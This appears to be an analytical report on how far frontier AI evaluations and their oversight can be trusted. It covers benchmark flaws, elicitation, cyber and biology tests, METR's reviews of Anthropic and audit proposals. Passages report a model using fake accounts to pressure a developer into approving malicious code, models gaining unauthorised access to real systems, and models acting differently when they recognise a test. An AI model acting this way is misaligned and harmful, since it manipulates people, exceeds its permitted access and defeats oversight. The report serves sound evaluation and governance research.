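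The audit covered 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The other seven had other kinds of fault.

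The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. But the 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on new models, had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found the opposite kind of error. The problems and their solutions are on the public internet, so a model may have seen them in training, which AI researchers call contamination. To test for it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so a second AI judge checked the strongest examples for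 leaks. The method shows that the models remembered some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Later scores suggest that the effect could be large. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% as of September 2026, or 15 failures on 500 problems. If the tests were unchanged, the leading model passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing what unreasonable tests require, neither of which the benchmark is supposed to measure.

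The two errors can also hide each other. Suppose a model can really repair 70 of 100 faults. Ten of its correct repairs fail because the tests are too strict, but it passes the tests for another 15 faults from memory, so it scores 75. A reviewer who corrected only the strict tests would raise the score to 85, further from the true figure of 70.

A third fault is that a test can be too lenient and pass a bad repair. OpenAI's audit could not reveal this because it looked only at problems that a model had failed. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original software to review repairs that had passed the automatic tests. They covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems, and would have rejected many of the repairs. Maintainers may reject working code because it is badly written, so this does not prove that the repairs failed to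 work. It does show that a pass is weak evidence that a model can do a programmer's job.

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark's 731 public problems too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to each problem, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

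The human engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. A developer that relied only on AI agents to check its benchmarks could therefore miss many of the faults that make a model look more capable than it is. Overly strict tests matter more for safety, because they can make a dangerous ability look absent.

### Elicitation and the limits of a low score

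Even when a benchmark has no faults, the score depends on elicitation. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environment and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, the same models performed significantly better.

The number of attempts matters a great deal for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who fails can often try again. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on how models performed in a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten attempts, and an average of 22 steps per attempt. If the model's true chance of success is 30%, a tester who makes only one attempt will see a failure 70%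 of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

A model reported to have "failed the test" could therefore still be almost certain to succeed within ten attempts.

AISI also plotted the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens (words or parts of words) each model had processed, up to 100 million. Such a plot is a useful check on elicitation. If a model is still making progress at the limit, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do. If the curve flattened well before the limit, allowing more tokens probably won't help, although better tools still might.

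Even strong elicitation cannot show the limits of a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. A reviewer would need to know this, because a conclusion based on past trends is least reliable when a model departs from them.

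Safety evaluations are also hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may act differently than it would in ordinary use. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models behaved better in such tests, but disagreed on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the newer models' scores are weak evidence of how they will behave after release.

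### A set-up error in AISI's hardest cyber test

AISI's later test, Zero Energy, used a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models on it.

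| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. AISI also disclosed that a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start.

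A reviewer should treat these conditions differently. Switching off the safeguards was sensible for a capability evaluation, because an attacker might steal the model or bypass its safeguards. The absence of defenders was also deliberate, but it means the result does not show whether the models could break into a company that was watching for attacks. The extra access was an accident, and it directly affects the test's purpose, which was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route into the network by itself, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If the extra access let the models skip a difficult first stage, the test measured their ability to do an easier task.

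The useful check is to correct the access and run the test again, because repeating the test unchanged does not solve this problem. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least about 78% of the time under the same conditions (0.78¹² is about 5%). But those conditions included the mistake, so a hundred more runs would only measure performance on the easier test more precisely.

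The comparison between models is more robust. If all three had the same head start, GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite it, and the newer models are clearly more capable. A reviewer would still ask how many GPT-6 Astra runs did not finish, and why. It would be reasonable to leave out runs that ended because a computer crashed, but leaving out runs that AISI stopped because the model was making no progress would exaggerate the model's success rate.

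AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The direction of any set-up error matters here. An accidental head start makes a model look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. An error that makes the test harder, such as a broken tool, can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. This second kind of error is also harder to notice, because a model that cannot use its tools looks much like one that lacks the skill. A good reviewer would therefore spend at least as much time on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as on its successes, and would want evidence that a person could have completed the task with the same tools.

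### Biology questions and work in a laboratory

The best models have outscored experts on written biology tests, including questions on planning and troubleshooting experiments. These results raised the concern that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The tests involve no laboratory work and no novices, so the only way to check this is to give novices a model and see what they can do in a laboratory.

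*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that require skills relevant to misuse. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants had only the internet. Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

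| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. However, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. The researchers also designed an analysis after the trial that combined the tasks. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

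The trial is evidence against the idea that a model's high score on written questions translates into a large advantage for a beginner in the lab. It did not show that the models were useless to novices, because only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

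The gap has at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The written tests may omit what matters most, such as manual skill and the habit of noticing when something has gone wrong. In that case developers need practical tests. Or the models may have had the knowledge, but the novices failed to draw it out. Participants received four hours of training in using the models and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but struggled to get accurate answers on one of the harder tasks. Their belief that the models had helped them declined over the eight weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the main obstacle was drawing out the knowledge, people with more practice would get more help from the same models, and the trial understated the danger.

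The result also goes out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, developers had released newer models. A developer cannot run an eight-week trial before every release, but it could run one occasionally and give the same models the written tests, to learn how well written scores predict practical success. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a model that scores 80% on a written test instead of 70% gives a novice much more help or no more help.

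### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer must eventually combine its evaluations into a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. The argument has eight main claims, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent.

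METR published its opinion of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

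Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

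The reason for a low risk estimate matters because limited ability is only a temporary protection. In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims its developer has missed, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is much more capable, the second figure might rise to 20% and the overall risk to 2%, even though the evidence about the model's aims was no worse. A board told only that the risk was low would not know that this conclusion might not hold for the next release.

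The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

METR has had more access on other occasions. In March, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier argument about the risk of AI automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. Such changes are better evidence of an effective check than a critical opinion alone, because they alter what readers and decision-makers see.

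The same subject came up again in November, when METR had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. A reviewer should report such a finding even when the overall conclusion stands, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

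### What insiders could have caught

Insiders could have caught most of the technical faults in these cases. They have a harder time finding the weak points in a developer's conclusion, because the people who wrote it have already decided that the evidence is good enough.

| Fault | Best placed to find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that reject correct code | Insider | Any skilled engineer with enough time can compare the test with the description |
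| Problems seen in training | Insider | Only the developer can search its own training data; outsiders must question the model |
| Bad repairs that pass | Outsider | The people who maintain the software know what they would accept |
| Wrong access in a cyber test | Whoever runs the test | They control the set-up and hold the records of each run |
| Written tests that do not predict practical help | Outsider | The developer benefits if a trial shows little danger |
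| A conclusion stronger than its evidence | Outsider | The authors chose the argument and have a stake in it |

Insiders who are able to find a fault may still take a long time to do so. After its 2024 review, OpenAI took another 18 months to discover how many overly specific tests remained. Outsiders don't always run better tests, either. AISI is independent of OpenAI, yet it made the mistake in its own cyber test, though it did well to disclose the mistake along with the result.

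An outsider can also help by asking for records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did in tests, and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

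Anthropic's staff had all the evidence, and METR did not find the fault. But without METR's involvement, the staff might not have looked at those transcripts again. The original search was too narrow, and the people who designed it had no particular reason to doubt it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not enough of an outsider because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. SE Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the work. METR's October review is some evidence to the contrary, since METR criticised Anthropic in it while Anthropic held a veto. This evidence is limited because the public might not hear about a review that Anthropic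 had blocked, or about criticism that a reviewer had softened to avoid a dispute.

Greater access can also make an outsider's conclusions harder for others to check. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but only someone with the same access could check.

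## Review duties and practices at AI developers

By December 2026 the EU and several US states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the leading developers had published policies on who reviews their assessments. None of these laws requires a developer to have a separate internal office that checks whether its capability and safety evaluations are technically sound. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring one. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, but did not have to.

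### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of that code on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The chapter was written on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

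Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, according to ITPro, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant companies have signed it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It calls technical talks with the companies its "first tool of choice". Like insurance supervisors' informal talks, these talks may leave no public record of how often companies give way.

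Commitment 8 of the Code deals with who is responsible for what. It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run activities such as research and product development |
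| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance to the board | For example, a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate |

The last three rows closely follow the three lines model. The third row has the same weakness as the actuarial function, because the executive who monitors the risk process is also responsible for the risk assessments. That executive has no product to sell, but would still be judging work from their own department.

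Assurance is therefore the role most like an independent technical check. It covers whether the company's "processes and measures" are adequate, but the Code does not specify how closely anyone must examine a particular test. An auditor could confirm that staff ran every evaluation on the list without noticing that one of them rejected correct answers. An auditor who took a broader view of the role could treat a bad test as a bad process and report it to the board. The Code allows either approach, as well as a different division of responsibilities, since the arrangement in the table is only one way to comply.

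The Code is more specific about resources, requiring the board to oversee whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A reviewer who suspects that a low score came from too few attempts needs computing power to run the model again and find out. The Code is weaker on the independence of the staff who assess risks, which it lists as one of several examples of what a healthy risk culture might include.

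### Model reports and outside evaluators

Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The second requirement is valuable because it should let the AI Office see when a low risk depends mainly on the model's limited abilities.

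The report must also include all relevant evaluation results, explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the attempts in a test, five random samples would include a spoiled attempt only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while fifty would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs some reason to suspect a fault.

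Companies must update the report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models. If a company acts in good faith and submits an interim version, the AI Office can let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The AI Office may therefore not receive the complete test results until three weeks after the model's public release.

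Several of the Code's technical standards address faults found in real evaluations. Testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. They should normally have at least 20 business days and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what to consider when setting that margin. Checking past accuracy resembles the actuarial function's comparison with experience, but the Code does not require it.

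Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier model that has been through the full process, or the company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but a company that would rather avoid outside testing has little reason to make the work attractive to them.

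An outside evaluator under the Code runs further tests but, unlike Ireland's outside actuaries, does not have to review the work of the company's own staff. The Code partly compensates by requiring the Model Report to include any available reports from outside evaluators, explain why the company chose those evaluators and state whether their findings affected its decision.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. METR's October review of Anthropic had no such protection, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

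### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a later bill, takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the two laws as very similar in scope and substance. Both require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California framework must describe the company's approach to internal governance and to using outside assessors. Because this provision requires only a description, a company whose evaluation team checks its own work could probably comply by saying so.

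Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law otherwise closely follows the other two, with a few additions such as stronger rules on internal whistleblower reports. According to Latham & Watkins, the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

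The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can establish that the developer ran the test and acted on the result. An auditor could do this without assessing whether a low score meant that the model was safe.

A federal bill would come closer to addressing that question. Three Republican and three Democratic members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. For very large developers, government-licensed "independent verification organizations" would also continually assess whether those frameworks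 adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Outside evaluations of each model, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit |
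| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly compliance audit from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, last recorded in a House committee | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

### Who reviews the assessments at each company

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Anthropic asks other people in the company to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

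The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the report only after that decision. Both must approve the report in one case, when the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

Anthropic improves on Solvency II's requirements in one respect, by giving the board and the Trust the internal feedback along with the finished report, so managers cannot keep a criticism from the directors by settling it in an earlier draft. But the procedure does not require the people who give feedback to be separate from those who ran the tests, and it makes nobody personally responsible for a technical opinion. If there is little feedback, the directors cannot tell whether the assessment was good or the reviewers were too busy to check it properly.

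As further safeguards, at least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree the policy specifies, and the report's public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers, so the managers whose work is under review no longer make these decisions alone.

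The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate there. It also asks for reviewers with reasons to be candid, such as revenue that does not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that would not have excluded HIH's actuary, who got most but not all of his work from the insurer.

OpenAI puts a standing Safety Advisory Group between the testers and the people who decide. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders from different departments and recommends what safeguards a model needs. It also evaluates risk levels and advises the company's leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI set up the group and a dedicated Preparedness team in 2023 (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*).

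In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its practices for the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the document also covers California's law and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The legal duties have therefore led OpenAI to describe its existing system more than to replace it so far.

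The Safety Advisory Group resembles an actuarial function more closely than anything in Anthropic's policy does, because its regular job is to review assessments. But it advises the executives, whereas the actuarial function reports to the board. Its members are also leaders from across the company, so some may have a stake in the release or be too senior to spend a week reading test transcripts.

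Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models describes a different kind of separation, between the people who build a model and the people who test it. A group outside the model development team ran some of the safety evaluations and kept the test material from the developers, who might otherwise have trained the model to do well on it. The testers' own mistakes, such as using a faulty tool or making too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, could still go unnoticed.

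### An internal audit function

In 2022 Schuett proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines model, despite the lack of good evidence that it reduces risk. The best argument for adopting it anyway is that it takes little effort to name who owns a risk, who challenges the owner and who reports to the board, and that confusion over these roles is itself harmful. The Code's Commitment 8 has since adopted much of the idea, so the debate is now about how the third line should work.

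Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the options. Internal auditors would report directly to the board and have wide access to the company's information, which lets them look more deeply and more often than most outsiders can. They could work at three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
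|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards reflect real behaviour | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who can override | Slowly | Low | Low |

The pace of AI development is the hardest problem for this proposal. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so an annual audit of one model would provide little information about the next. Audits before every release would catch more, but would take time from the specialists who run the evaluations. Gomez and colleagues respond that a company can audit each level at a different pace, and that many developers already let outsiders test models before release, which provides much of the necessary access.

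This answer is reasonable, but the table also shows that a company under pressure would economise by relying on governance audits, which are cheap, last longest and delay nothing. These audits would not have found the overly strict coding tests or the set-up mistake in AISI's cyber test, because those were faults at the model level.

Independence is the other concern, especially at companies whose founders still run them. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an employed head of audit brings in outside specialists. The specialists supply skills and some independence, while the head of audit controls who sees sensitive material. Insurers' internal auditors are banned from operational work, and the same ban would be useful at AI developers, because a developer with few qualified people will be tempted to use its auditors to run tests.

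### Outside audits with four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors, rather than the developers themselves, should verify developers' claims about safety and security, using deep access to non-public information. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and hard for non-experts to interpret.

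Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At level 4, they would check continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

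The levels would make it harder to oversell a review. METR's October review offered a low level of assurance because it relied on Anthropic's own report. A reader who knew this would be less likely to take the review's agreement that the risk was low as proof. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which suits a field where a new model can invalidate a conclusion reached a month earlier.

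The main obstacle is a shortage of agreed standards to audit against and of people who could do the work. An audit without standards can turn into a checklist, and a false certificate may be worse than none if customers or regulators stop asking questions because of it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and that pilot audits are the way to develop standards and staff.

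Some of the safeguards proposed in the paper would make the shortage worse at first. The paper calls for waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. But most of the expertise is inside the companies, as a Fortune (2026) article supporting independent verification points out, so a long waiting period would bar many of the people best able to find faults. Some of the people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that could sell audits, which is a reason to test the proposals in pilots before writing them into law, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

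### Liability insurance instead of a chosen auditor

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the way most such schemes pay for verification. Under the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals, the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it, so a strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. If three verifiers each have a 20% chance of accepting a weak safety argument, and judge it independently, a developer allowed to approach all three has a 49% chance that at least one will accept it.

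A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill, SB 813, would have offered developers protection from liability if they met a private organisation's standards, but it failed.

Brundage and colleagues propose addressing the conflict of interest through disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways to pay for audits. AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose the insurer, but an insurer that accepted a weak safety argument would have to pay for the resulting harm. Gaver and Paterson attribute the strictness of the largest accounting firms to fear of lawsuits, which lends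 this proposal some support.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that an insurer covering several AI developers would gain from safety research that helps all of them. Similarly, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant has no financial reason to count the benefit to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers most of the street does. In a separate commentary, the institute argues that liability adjusts automatically to the size of the risk, while fixed rules require lawmakers to know the right precautions in advance.

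Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers are retreating because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. CSIS is writing mainly about businesses that use AI. An insurer of OpenAI or Anthropic would know which models it was covering, but it would still have to judge whether the evaluations of those models were any good.

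A second problem is that insurers bear only a small part of a catastrophic loss. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage, and its insurance policy pays at most €1 billion. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only €10 million. A €20 million precaution that halved the risk would save the public €250 million a year but the insurer only €5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it. Higher compulsory cover would narrow the gap, provided insurers were willing to sell it.

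Supporters of independent verification reply that insurance and audits depend on each other. Fortune argues that verification would make an insurance market possible by giving insurers a basis for pricing. That is probably right, and it weakens the case for replacing audits with insurance, because the insurer would have to commission its own technical review or rely on somebody else's. An EU insurer that sold this cover would also need its actuarial function to say whether the premiums were sufficient, with almost no past claims to go on.

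## A technical review duty for AI developers modelled on the actuarial one

An auditor, regulator or insurer who relies on a developer's evaluations needs to know whether those evaluations are technically sound. To help them find out, the law could require each large developer to have a technical review function modelled on the actuarial function. This internal office would vet capability and safety evaluations and report to the board. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the actuarial duties to AI evaluations, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis.

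Some existing ideas resemble this duty. The internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues describe would also report to the board, but it would cover everything from access controls to the board's own oversight. In The European Actuary's *Addressing AI risk in the industry* (2026), an interviewee mentions research into whether the actuarial function could be responsible for the risk of AI models, but that research concerns the models insurers use.

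US bank regulation offers a closer precedent. In earlier guidance, the Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge" of banks' financial models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea.

Six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also promised similar checks in an agreement they signed with the White House on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team could become a technical review function if it also checked whether a low test score means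 that a model is safe, but the agreement does not specifically require this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### The duties one by one

| Actuarial duty | Counterpart at an AI developer | Match |
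|---|---|---|
| Check methods and assumptions | Check that the tasks, grading and elicitation suit the danger in question | Close |
| Check data | Check the test tasks, the transcripts and the records of each run | Close, except that a model may tamper with the records |
| Assess uncertainty and sensitivity | Give a range for each score and show how it changes with more time, attempts or tools | Close for scores, loose for overall risk |
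| Compare estimates with experience | Compare past conclusions with later tests, misuse and incidents | Loose; fails for catastrophes |
| Give an opinion on underwriting policy | Give an opinion on the policy for releasing models | Loose; fails for premiums |
| Give an opinion on reinsurance | Give an opinion on safeguards | Loose |
| Report in writing to the board | Do the same, before each major release | Close |

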